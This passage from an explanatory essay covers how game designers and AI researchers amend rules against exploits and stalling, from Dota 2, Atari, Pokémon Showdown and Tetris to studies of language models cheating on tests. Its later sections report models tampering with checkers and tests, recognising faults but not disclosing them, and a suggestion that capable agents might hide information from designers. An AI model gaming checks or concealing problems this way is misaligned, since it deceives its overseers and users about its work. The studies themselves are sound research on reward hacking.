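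Patches also cause problems for agents already trained on a game. A major update to a game like Dota 2 changes hundreds of details, so records of earlier matches no longer describe how the game works. OpenAI faced this problem while training OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played Dota 2 against professionals. The game's publisher, Valve, kept releasing new versions during the training, which lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. The agents had to play the latest version because their human opponents did.

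Starting again after each change would have cost too much. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a set of methods they called surgery, which transfers an agent's neural network to a changed game or a changed design. In the simplest case, the new policy has to choose actions with the same probabilities as the old one in every situation:

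new policy(o) = old policy(o), for every observation o

Engineers can give the network an extra piece of information, for instance, by connecting the new input with a weight of zero. The input then has no effect at first, and further training can increase the weight if the information is useful. For some changes an exact match was impossible, so Berner and colleagues used an approximate one.

Surgery preserves the agent's existing behavior, which may no longer be best. If Valve halves the damage of a spell, the transferred agent will keep casting it as before until it has played enough matches to learn that the spell is weaker. Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, many of them after their own changes to the agent rather than Valve's changes to the game.

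They also made small adjustments to the reward when the game's version changed. The reward included shaping signals for events such as collecting resources and losing characters. A patch that changes how much a resource helps a team can make such a signal less accurate, even if nobody edits the reward. A designer who amends a game may therefore have to check every score that depends on it.

OpenAI switched to version 7.21d of Dota 2 eight days before OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. OpenAI Five won 2–0. Later that month it played 7,257 public matches, which OpenAI held partly to see whether people could exploit it. It won 99.4 percent of them, counting as wins the 3,140 matches that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

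## Limiting inputs and ending stalled games

Designers can also restrict which inputs players may use or change when a match ends, without changing the rest of the game or its scoring. They often do this because someone has discovered that players can do better by not finishing the match.

### When stalling pays

A player who is likely to lose should stall if losing lowers the score and waiting does not. Suppose a win earns 100 points and a loss loses 100. A player who waits forever scores 0, while one who plays on with probability p of winning scores 100p − 100(1 − p) on average. That average is negative when p is below one half, so the player should stall in every position that is worse than even. A learning agent that discounts future rewards has a further reason to delay, because a later loss counts for less.

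The designer could penalize waiting. Suppose losing deducts 100 points, each idle step deducts 0.1, and the game stops at a fixed number of steps with no further penalty. Ignoring discounting, stalling is better than losing if the cap is below 1,000 steps. An agent that stalls gives up 50 points under a cap of 500 steps and 150 under a cap of 1,500. Shortening the cap to get rid of stalling can therefore make stalling more attractive.

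Counting a timeout as a loss avoids this problem. Stalling for 500 steps would then bring a total penalty of 150, and no cap could make the penalty for stalling smaller than the penalty for losing at once. But a slow player who was winning when time ran out would also lose.

If the agent discounts its rewards, a longer cap may not help at all. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.1 points per step, the total discounted penalty for idling forever is only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points, compared with 100 for an immediate loss. The designer would have to raise the step penalty above 1 point to make endless waiting worse than losing immediately.

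The program that paused Tetris just before losing searched ahead for button presses that raised values in the console's memory, rather than maximising a sum of rewards. Waiting often counted as progress, and Murphy sometimes found that all the program's candidate continuations consisted of pressing nothing. He therefore limited the weight given to any one snippet of play and kept some continuations completely random.

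Removing the pause button would therefore have stopped only one kind of waiting. It would probably have been enough in Tetris, where the pieces keep falling. But in Super Mario Bros., Mario could avoid danger by standing at the start of the level until the game's timer ran out.

### Stopping rules for Atari agents

Researchers often compare learning agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator with more than 60 Atari 2600 games. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) examined how the rules for ending a game affect the results.

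Agents stall in some of these games even without using a pause button. In Tennis and Pitfall, an agent that tries random actions loses many more points than it gains, so it learns to do nothing, which in Tennis means not serving. Many other games, such as Breakout, don't start until the player presses a button, and some require another press after each lost life. An agent that hasn't learned to press the button can waste a long stretch of training.

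Removing inputs can't prevent this kind of stalling, because the agent stalls by not pressing a necessary button. Earlier researchers often restricted agents to the buttons that do something in a given game. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend always allowing all 18 actions so that the agent gets no game-specific help, although they think this probably makes the start button harder to find.

Most researchers instead capped each episode at five or 30 minutes of play. These caps guarantee that every game ends, but they don't stop agents from learning to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall. They also distort the scores of good agents. In Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Several of the best agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until the cap. Human record holders had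 played for several hours.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed ending an episode after five minutes without reward or after 100 hours in total. They tested Rainbow, which was a leading learning method at the time, and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN. The table shows the median score over 58 games, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the human world record.

| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN | Games above the record (Rainbow, Rainbow-IQN) |
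|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 0, 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 1, 1 |
| 5 minutes without reward | 2.83% | 3.13% | 3, 4 |

The medians hardly changed, because in most games neither agent was good enough for the cap to matter. But with longer games, Rainbow-IQN learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none.

The new rule was also meant to deal with an emulator fault. BattleZone regularly got stuck in a state where even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game, and Yar's Revenge sometimes did the same. One such episode could ruin a whole training run. The rule solves that problem well, but it does less about deliberate inactivity. It limits how much computer time an agent wastes by stalling, but an agent that refuses to serve in Tennis still finishes with 0, which is better than the negative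 score it would probably get by playing.

The rule measures the time since the last reward, so an agent can satisfy it by collecting something small every few minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues found agents that did this, though not in response to the rule. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent kept taking the same one until the game timed out. The researchers saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

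Montezuma's Revenge has a treasure room where an agent can repeatedly collect 1,000 points without advancing to the next level. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with this by checking for consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points during evaluation. This check catches the known loop but might miss one in which the agent picks up something else between those rewards.

### Current practice with stalled agents

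Researchers have not settled on the 2019 rules. *ANO* (2026), which tests a training method on Atari games, caps Atlantis at 27,000 steps because a good agent would otherwise never finish the game. At four frames per step, this equals the old 30-minute limit.

Many researchers also still end a training episode when the agent loses its first life. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does this and describes it as the standard convention. Toromanoff and colleagues had advised ending training episodes only when the game is over, because ending them at a lost life gives the agent information about the particular game that helps it learn to avoid death.

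In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text in fixed runs of 30 seconds of game time, restarting the game immediately if the model lost early. They had found that ending runs when the model ran out of lives made scores sensitive to the prompt, because a short instruction to survive could lengthen the run and raise the score. With a fixed window, staying alive doesn't extend the run, and a model that does nothing loses time it could use to score. However, 30-second runs can't show whether a model would do well in a long game.

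Other researchers try to detect a lack of progress directly. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tests agents in mazes and stops them after 30 consecutive steps in which their position, their inventory and the maze's mechanisms all stay the same. This rule ended 139 of 150 episodes. An agent could avoid this by walking back and forth between two squares, so the paper also caps each episode at three times the number of actions in the best solution, which gives agents more time in harder mazes.

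An action limit that suits one game can be too low for another. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with several levels each. A run ends if the agent makes no progress after a reminder that it is stuck, or takes 1,500 actions on one level. The longest human baseline for a level is 578 actions, but the paper says 1,500 may still be restrictive and recommends a higher limit for anyone seeking the best possible score.

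### Pokémon Showdown's Endless Battle Clause

People who write rules against stalling have the same trouble defining progress. Pokémon Showdown is an online simulator of Pokémon battles, and Smogon, a community of competitive players, sets the rules for many of them. Each Pokémon has up to four moves and can use each a limited number of times. Once it has used them all up, it can only Struggle, an attack that usually hurts the attacker as well, so most battles have to end.

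Hugendugen's *Endless Battle Clause* describes a strategy that got around this. A player trapped an opposing Pokémon and outlasted it until it had no usable move but Struggle, then kept healing it with the move Heal Pulse so it never fainted. The player's own Pokémon didn't run out of moves because it held a Leppa Berry, which restores uses of a move, and could recover the berry with the move Recycle. The opponent could end the battle only by forfeiting.

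The first version of the clause banned any set of moves that could intentionally cause an endless battle. In practice, the administrators banned only the combination of Leppa Berry, Heal Pulse and Recycle. Players soon pointed out that they could replace Heal Pulse with Pain Split, which also heals the opponent. If the opponent was too weak to do much damage, they could also use Fling to keep it from running out of moves. The administrators banned both combinations, but players found so many more that the administrators eventually banned Leppa Berry with either Recycle or Harvest, an ability that regrows berries. Hugendugen had wanted a narrower rule but thought few legitimate strategies used these pairs.

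Smogon also has a more general wording, which forbids players from intentionally leaving an opponent no way to end the game except by forfeiting. Like other catch-all clauses, it requires someone to judge each case, here by deciding what the player intended. The developers needed a test that the simulator could apply by itself in ordinary online battles.

Zarel, the creator of Pokémon Showdown, reported in *Ban Heal Pulse in singles?* that players could still create endless battles, and suggested banning Heal Pulse from one-on-one battles. In another thread, *Banning Leppa Berry*, he described a more ambitious version of the clause that tested for progress. Each turn, a Pokémon had to use up part of its supply of moves or become "confined". A confined Pokémon had to lose health, which would eventually end the battle, or become "stale", which would eventually trigger the clause.

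Players could satisfy this rule while making very little progress. Zarel had already raised the required loss from a single health point to 1 percent of maximum health every two turns. He also noticed that a player could avoid confinement by using up a move only once every four turns. A full team can have 64 × 4 × 6 = 1,536 move uses, so a player might stretch a battle to about 6,000 turns without breaking the rule.

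The progress test also flagged players who weren't stalling. According to a developer in *Endless Battle Clause in GSC (and RBY/RSE)*, the old clause sometimes triggered because a Pokémon was paralysed or frozen and couldn't move for several turns. The developer rewrote it to remove as many of these false alarms as possible. However, a player in *Ladder Balanced Hackmons* thought one version of the test, which made a Pokémon stale after five turns without using up a move, stopped almost every kind of endless stalling without collateral damage.

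Tea Guzzler explains in *Proposal Update Endless Battle Clause* that, under the rewritten clause, specific events make a Pokémon stale, such as being healed by Heal Pulse or benefiting from a recycled berry. After turn 100, the clause ends the battle if every Pokémon on the field is stale, at least one of them can't leave, and an opponent made at least one of them stale.

A player can still stall against a Pokémon with the ability Poison Heal. It recovers health on its own, so the staller never has to heal it and it never becomes stale. The clause can also give the victim a tie instead of a win. Normally the player whose team can keep restoring berries loses, but the battle is a tie if both teams can. This applies even if the victim brought a Pokémon that can restore berries for ordinary reasons and never sent it into battle. One participant in the discussion preferred to let some endless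 battles through because they considered false alarms worse.

A simpler backstop rule declares a tie after 1,000 turns. Players can't evade this limit, but a player who would otherwise lose can hold out for the tie. If neither side can make progress safely, both may do best to keep switching Pokémon. Another participant pointed out that a staller could make an opponent choose between spending an hour or two on a tie worth 4 rating points and losing 36 by forfeiting.

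The limit also hurts slow strategies in older versions of the game, where a player can wear an opponent down with Struggle over more than 1,000 turns. One player asked for a 2,000-turn limit, but another calculated that a game of that length would take 5.5 hours at ten seconds per turn. The developer considered 1,000 arbitrary but valued a rule that anyone could understand.

Before there was a turn limit, tournament directors had to decide when a battle had stalled. *Time/turn limits on games* discusses a 2016 tournament match between ABR and tele that lasted 1,287 turns and seven hours. The directors were ready to declare a tie if both players only switched Pokémon, but tele attacked about every 20 turns, so the match continued. ABR, who had more free time, reminded tele of the busy schedule tele had posted, and eventually won. Some players thought the match showed that games needed a clock.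 Others replied that ABR had been winning all along and that a time limit would have forced him to take unnecessary risks.

### A finish line for Tetris

Competitive Tetris ran into trouble because players became too good at surviving. *Keeping Classic Tetris Interesting* (2022) describes how this happened in the Nintendo Entertainment System version, where the higher score wins a match. The level rises as players clear lines, and pieces fall faster until level 29, where they drop one row every frame, or about 60 rows per second. Players called this level the "killscreen" because hardly anyone could survive it. Before reaching it, they had to score as efficiently as possible by clearing four lines at once, a move known as a Tetris.

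Holding down a direction button moves a piece sideways ten times a second. Skilled players could reach about 20 by tapping the button quickly. In late 2020, a 14-year-old known as Cheez revealed a technique called rolling, in which a player drums the fingers of one hand on the underside of the controller to push the button into the thumb of the other. This allows 30 presses a second, enough to keep playing on level 29 and beyond.

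The pieces never get faster after that, so endurance started to matter more than efficiency. In July 2022, the world champion, Dog, scored 1.6 million points against a player called Fractal and lost his last chance to score on level 43. Fractal, who was 400,000 points behind, spent four minutes clearing one or two lines at a time, passed Dog's score and let the pieces pile up.

For its September 2022 event, the online tournament Classic Tetris Monthly planned to add a second killscreen at level 49. Custom hardware would make the pieces fall twice as fast, which would end almost every game quickly.

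This rule counts cleared lines, which makes it harder to evade than a test for progress. The pieces keep falling, so players have to clear lines to survive, and every ten lines bring them a level closer to the end. A cautious player can still clear the 200 lines between levels 29 and 49 in ones and twos and beat an opponent who took risks and whose game ended earlier. But if both players start on the same level and reach level 49, they have had the same number of lines to score with, so the result again depends on how efficiently they scored.

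Ending games at level 29 would disadvantage players who can survive longer. The record at the time was 6,492,500 points, in a game that lasted 40 minutes. The article argues that such a limit would make a world championship less meaningful, because playing at that speed is a skill players have worked to develop. The Classic Tetris World Championship decided to leave the game unchanged in 2022, and the article predicted marathon matches in the later rounds.

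Other proposals changed the players' goal. The player HydrantDude organised matches that started on level 29, where the winner was whoever reached 300,000 points in fewer lines. In *From Below*, a similar game, each level at top speed makes one more row at the bottom impossible to clear, until there is no room left.

Some players instead held competitions in which everyone had to move pieces by holding down the button, as most players had before fast tapping and rolling took over. This restored the old balance between speed and efficiency without changing the game, but led to arguments about whether everyone was following the rule.

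### Automated keys in Counter-Strike 2

Valve faced a similar question about technique in August 2024. To shoot accurately in Counter-Strike 2, a moving player has to stop first, and the quickest way is to tap the key for the opposite direction. PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* describes this as a core skill that a keyboard feature called Snap Tap made trivial. Players could get similar help from "null binds", short scripts they set up in the game.

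Valve banned scripts and hardware that perform several actions from a single input in Counter-Strike 2. GamingOnLinux's *Valve bans keyboard automation in Counter-Strike 2 update* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that coordination and reaction time had always been key to mastering the game. Rolling in Tetris would be allowed under the same rule, since the player still makes every press.

Valve enforced the ban partly by changing the game so that a single key could no longer trigger more than one movement or attack command. This stopped null binds without Valve having to identify cheats, but it also disabled binds that jump and throw a grenade together. Dust2.us' *CS2 8/19 Update* (2024) reports that many players welcomed the end of null binds but regretted losing jump binds, which had been standard for years.

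A game can't switch off a feature inside a player's keyboard, so Valve had to detect it and remove suspected users from matches on its official servers. On the day of the update, Dot Esports reported that the game was kicking innocent players who pressed the left and right keys in quick succession. The detection was apparently too sensitive. Making it less sensitive would reduce these mistakes but might let through a keyboard that imitated the small irregularities of human timing.

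The tournament organisers ESL and BLAST also adopted the ban. According to GINX TV, the team Heroic forfeited a map it had won in ESL Pro League because its player René "TeSeS" Madsen had accidentally used Snap Tap. Valve later let community server operators use its detection system.

### Unreliable buttons for learning agents

Researchers sometimes restrict an agent's inputs to stop it from succeeding without reacting to the game. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always lead to the same result. An agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of presses, even if it would fail as soon as anything changed. Murphy's program also relied on determinism, because button presses that looked promising in its search would have the same result when played.

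Toromanoff and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", which other researchers had proposed earlier. At each step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This soon disrupts a memorised sequence, but an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself.

Sticky actions make precise play harder even for an agent that reacts to what it sees. If it needed to change buttons on five consecutive steps, all five changes would take effect only 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, of the time. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent of the way from random play to the world record. They had also given it all 18 actions and removed the signal that it had lost a life, so it's unclear how much of the drop sticky actions caused.

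*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* uses a milder measure, starting each episode with up to 30 steps in which the agent does nothing. The agent's later inputs all take effect, but if nothing else is random, it could in principle memorise a separate sequence for each starting point. Fu and colleagues turned sticky actions off to remove randomness from their tests. The models they tested were not training on the games, so they had little opportunity to memorise a winning sequence.

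## How human players and learning agents respond to an amendment

When Valve banned keyboard features that automate key presses in Counter-Strike 2, players could read the announcement and turn them off the same day. A learning agent trained only on reward can't read an announcement, so an amendment changes its behaviour only by changing its training rewards or its environment. A rule that works well on people may therefore have no effect on an agent.

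### Five differences between people and agents

Human players usually know what a rule is for. If a rule forbids planting the bomb where the other team can't reach it, players can infer that the organiser wants the other team to have a chance, and apply the same idea to a spot the rulebook doesn't mention. A learning agent only receives a lower reward after certain actions. It may then avoid other actions that its neural network treats as similar, but the reward doesn't show which similarities matter. But people can know a rule's purpose and still disregard it, as the Apex Legends players did when they reached Master rank by hiding in a shooting game.

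People can also lose things outside the match. ESIC banned coaches for up to three years, and they could lose income and reputation as a result. Public anger seems to have led Fnatic to forfeit a replay that it might have won. An agent has no career to protect, and deleting a misbehaving agent and training a new one deters nothing, because the new agent's training contains no trace of what happened to the old one.

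A person who discovers an exploit can report it or save it for an important match, as Fnatic did for two months. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar incentive in business, where someone who notices a gap in a contract may keep quiet because pointing it out would reveal valuable information. An agent trained only on reward uses an exploit openly once training favours it, so researchers who watch it play can see the fault. But the agent doesn't report the fault, and anyone who saw only the CoastRunners agent's score would have thought it was racing very well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a far more capable agent might withhold information from its designers to stop them from rewriting its reward.

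Agents also make many more attempts. If random play produced an exploit once in 10 million matches, a person who played ten matches a day for ten years would play 36,500 and almost certainly never see it. An agent that played 380 million episodes, the number that preceded box surfing in hide-and-seek, would come across it about 38 times. A million people playing ten matches a day would also produce it about once a day, but whoever saw it would have to notice what had happened and work out how to repeat it. Training automatically makes an agent more likely to repeat any action that brought more reward.

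Finally, an amendment can affect people as soon as they hear about it, sometimes before they know whether it matters. League of Legends players seem to have taken up Urgot because they read that he had become stronger. An agent's policy depends on the rewards it received during training, so if OpenAI had corrected the CoastRunners score after training, the boat would have kept circling. A change to the environment takes effect immediately. If a ledge is removed, the agent can no longer stand on it, but it may keep trying to reach it until further training changes its policy.

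### When a penalty is only a price

Imagine two versions of a racing game. In one, the rules forbid drivers to cut a corner and deduct 5 points if they do. In the other, the organiser sells the shortcut for 5 points. Most people would call the first cheating and the second a purchase. A learning agent gets the same rewards in both versions, so the same training leads to the same policy. In each case, the reward for cutting the corner is

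new reward = old reward − 5

and nothing in it records why the designer subtracted the 5. A large enough penalty, detected reliably enough, will stop the agent from cutting the corner, but only because the shortcut has become too expensive.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested a penalty that works this way. They gave language models arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. A small program checks the answer, but the model can also tamper with the program or the puzzle. The amended reward pays 1 for a real solution, 1 − p for a pass obtained by tampering, and 0 for a failure. If the model solves a puzzle honestly with probability q, an honest attempt earns q on average. Tampering that always succeeds is therefore more profitable whenever

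q < 1 − p

With a penalty of 0.25, the model does better by cheating on any puzzle it has less than a 75 percent chance of solving. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold falls to 25 percent. If the model can't solve a puzzle, it does better by cheating at any penalty below 1.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible of their models, on about 15,600 worked examples from another model, roughly 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then raised its cheating rate above 96 percent in the final evaluation. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the rate stayed below 20 percent and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly. Honest solutions probably earned more reward than cheating on most puzzles, because the model solved about 78 percent of them when trained without the cheating examples.

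Professional players treat penalties as prices too. A basketball team that is behind near the end of a game will deliberately foul to stop the clock and accept that the other team will get free throws. Sirlin would say that a player who wants to win should weigh the penalty against the benefit. A fixed fine that a player can easily afford probably works as a price, even if it is labeled a penalty in the rulebook.

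The coach bug in Counter-Strike suggests that people don't only weigh the expected penalty against the gain. For years, coaches had almost no chance of being caught, so a coach who cared only about the expected penalty would have used the bug whenever it helped. Many did, but several others who ran into it left it alone. Some may have feared discovery or seen little advantage in it, but others may have thought it was wrong. An organiser can also suspend a player who keeps using an exploit and paying the fines, so that the player can no longer use it. A researcher can end the episode when an agent uses an exploit, but to the agent this is just another penalty, equal to the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

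### How courts and customs fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that people can live with imperfect rules because other institutions complete them. In economics, a complete contingent contract specifies the reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. They cite the CoastRunners boat and conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

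"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room with a person whose contract pays only for moving boxes. If a vase appears in the robot's path, the robot knocks it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The person would walk around the vase, expecting otherwise to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. Courts and customs add an implied term to the contract, and the worker can usually predict it.

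Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the general problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to learn to predict what a community would condemn and to treat that condemnation as a penalty, rather than have a fixed set of values programmed into it. As evidence that people start learning this early, they cite experiments in which very young children objected when someone broke the arbitrary rules of a game the children had just learned.

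Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, either because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or because a court will have better information. Game designers similarly release patches they expect to revise, and organisers write catch-all clauses against exploits and leave officials to judge cases later. Players who read such a clause know that officials will fill the gap, and they can try to predict how.

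These predictions are useful only if the community roughly agrees about what counts as fair. Few players could have predicted DreamHack's changing rulings on Fnatic's boost. An organisation such as ESIC can make rulings more consistent, but it can't create a custom where players disagree about fairness.

Researchers who watch a learning agent and then correct its reward act as its court, but their judgment comes too late. An agent trained only on reward doesn't anticipate the correction the way a worker anticipates being fired, so it follows the uncorrected reward until they amend it and retrain the agent.

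Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a lesson from economics. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, it can be better to pay less for the measurable part. For example, a school may pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that they don't spend all their time preparing pupils for tests. Similarly, if courtesy to other drivers is hard to measure, a researcher could lower a self-driving car's reward for speed. The car then gains less by neglecting courtesy, but it also has less reason to drive quickly.

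### Precise rules and catch-all clauses

An organiser still has to decide how much to write down in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the same choice in law. By Kaplow's definitions, ESL's list of pixel boosts is a rule because its content is settled before anyone plays. A clause against unsporting play is a standard because an adjudicator decides afterwards what it covers.

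Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to investigate the conduct beforehand. Standards cost more to use because players must guess what an official will decide, and the official must then work it out. A precise rule is therefore cheaper when the same question comes up often. If D is the cost of writing the rule, n is the number of cases, and s and r are the costs of handling each case under the standard and the rule, then the rule is cheaper when

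n × (s − r) > D

Suppose officials need 40 hours to investigate an exploit and write a precise ban. Each dispute takes them six hours under a general clause and one hour under the ban. Writing the ban saves time if more than eight disputes arise.

By Kaplow's reasoning, players who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning they learn only after the match. He distinguishes when a requirement's meaning is settled from how detailed it is. A ban on all boosts would be a rule, but a crude one that blocks many harmless positions. A standard can be detailed, for instance if the organiser publishes the factors that officials will consider.

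This gives organisers an economic reason to start with a catch-all clause and add specific bans later. Once an exploit is common, officials may face too many disputes to judge each one, as in Pokémon Showdown's online battles.

By the same calculation, enforcing a catch-all clause on a learning agent would take a huge amount of human labor. A person who spent one minute judging each of 380 million hide-and-seek episodes would need more than 700 years without a break. A language model could judge them with less human labor, as one did for finished agents in Gran Turismo. But if it judged every episode, its verdicts would be part of the reward, and the agent could learn to fool it, as the robot claw fooled its human judges.

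A catch-all clause also can't deter an agent of this kind in advance. Human players may avoid a doubtful tactic as soon as the clause appears, but the agent has to be penalized for that tactic, or for something similar, before it learns to avoid it.

### Telling a language model not to cheat

Language models complicate this comparison because they can read a rule, explain its purpose and apply it without further training. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 examined whether these abilities are enough to stop them from exploiting a test.

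Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. An honest solution couldn't pass, so every pass counted as cheating. They compared four prompts on short, single-file problems. All four prompts forbade changing the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to tailor its code to the tests. They made a similar comparison on larger, multi-file software projects.

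In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers. The models worked with no instruction against cheating, a brief instruction in the prompt, or a written policy that named the prohibited shortcuts. Gomez chose models that cheated at least 8 percent of the time without an instruction, so the cheating rates don't represent models in general.

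In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build statistical models from data with a misleading shortcut. The shortcut raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Half the runs included a rule warning against such shortcuts.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks with contradictory tests. In a follow-up, they added one sentence giving the written specification priority over the tests.

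| Experiment | Models | Cheating with the weaker or no instruction | Cheating with the stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Gomez, brief instruction | Eight models | 23.6% | 16.9% |
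| Gomez, written policy | Eight models | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Ozer and Nti | Seven models | 0–100%, depending on the model | 0% |

Instructions usually reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the effect varied between models. In the BAITBENCH experiment, the rule reduced GPT-5.4's cheating rate from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games, including Wordle. They found that the models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it explicitly forbade exploits, but the rate didn't reach zero.

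Ozer and Nti eliminated cheating in all 280 follow-up runs by adding a sentence to the prompt. The original prompt told models to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. It didn't say which mattered more, so some of the cheating may have come from models misjudging which instruction took priority. Two Claude models never cheated even without the extra sentence, so they apparently read the original prompt as the researchers intended. The follow-up had only 40 runs per model, on easy tasks, so a model's true cheating rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

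Ambiguity can't explain all of the cheating, because models also broke explicit rules. On the large projects, Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 often used methods that didn't change the test files, such as writing code that recognised a particular test. Making the test files read-only stopped models from changing them but not from using these other methods.

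Models often cheated even when they recognised a problem. For six of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, at least 88 percent of the cheating runs showed that the agent was aware something was wrong with the method. Three of the models in Ozer and Nti's main experiment cheated in 65 to 86 percent of runs. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the contradiction in 95 percent of episodes, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. One of the three, GPT-5.6, had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers asked what it would do in hypothetical workplace dilemmas.

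Promises and threats of consequences outside the task had little effect. Roth and colleagues promised models rewards for winning, or threatened to punish or replace them if they lost. This barely changed how often the models cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the greater pressure. Ozer and Nti told some models that a human auditor would review every change to a file, but found no reliable effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neither team followed through, so the results can't show how models would respond to consequences they had experienced before.

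Giving models a way to report the problem worked better. Gomez added a tool for reporting faulty tests to an independent authority. The tool alone reduced cheating from 23.6 to 15 percent, and combining it with the written policy reduced cheating to 5.3 percent. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, two Gemini models did all of the remaining cheating, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, which reduced GPT-5's cheating on large projects from 54 to 9 percent but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These models, unlike Fnatic, had no later match to save an exploit for.

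Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to cheat even when the model can understand the rules. Thaman found exploits in 13.9 percent of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and in 0.6 percent of runs by a closely related model.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested instructions during reinforcement learning. In the milder prompt, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to modify the checking program and to solve the puzzle with legitimate arithmetic. In the stricter one, they forbade any tricks and warned that tricks would invalidate the solution. Both prompts kept cheating below 20 percent and suppressed it faster than the penalties did. But the model solved only about 40 percent of the puzzles honestly under the milder prompt and none under the stricter one. Both prompts would have looked successful from the cheating rates alone, because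 failing a puzzle without tampering doesn't count as cheating.

In another version, a sentence in the prompt described the loophole during training and was removed afterwards. The model cheated almost every time with the sentence present, but hardly ever without it. It had learned to cheat in response to that sentence, so deleting it changed the model's behaviour without any retraining.

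## When patching one exploit at a time must end

Designers usually deal with exploits one at a time, as players or agents reveal them, and would like to know whether this work ever ends. Patching has converged when a search of stated strength finds no further exploits and legitimate play is still possible. The exploits must eventually run out if five premises hold:

- The exploits are finite in kind, so a limited number of patches could cover them all.
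- Each patch removes its exploit for good.
- Patches create fewer exploits than they remove.
- The search eventually finds every exploit that remains.
- The game and its players stay the same while the designer works.

Under these premises, each patch lowers the expected number of exploits until none are left. If a premise fails, patching might still end, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Finite kinds and lasting patches

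If matches have a maximum length, a computer game has a finite number of possible matches and therefore of exploits, but far too many to patch individually. An Atari agent with 18 possible actions can play ten steps in about 3.6 trillion ways. A patch therefore has to cover many sequences of actions at once, and a "kind" of exploit is the set of exploits that a single patch removes.

The number of kinds of exploit depends on how broad the patches are. In Pokémon Showdown, restricting the Leppa Berry dealt with a whole family of endless battles that administrators had been banning one combination at a time. Narrow patches can turn one weakness into a long series of exploits. If players always camp for one second less than the limit allows, a designer who starts from Sirlin's three-minute limit and lowers it by a second each time would need 180 patches to reach zero, a limit that bans standing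 still.

A patch can also stop working later. In the invented boat race, a finishing bonus of 100 kept the boat from looping only until somebody changed the discount factor. Occasional failures just add work. If one patch in four fails, fixing an exploit takes 1 / 0.75 patches on average, so fixing 20 exploits takes about 27 patches.

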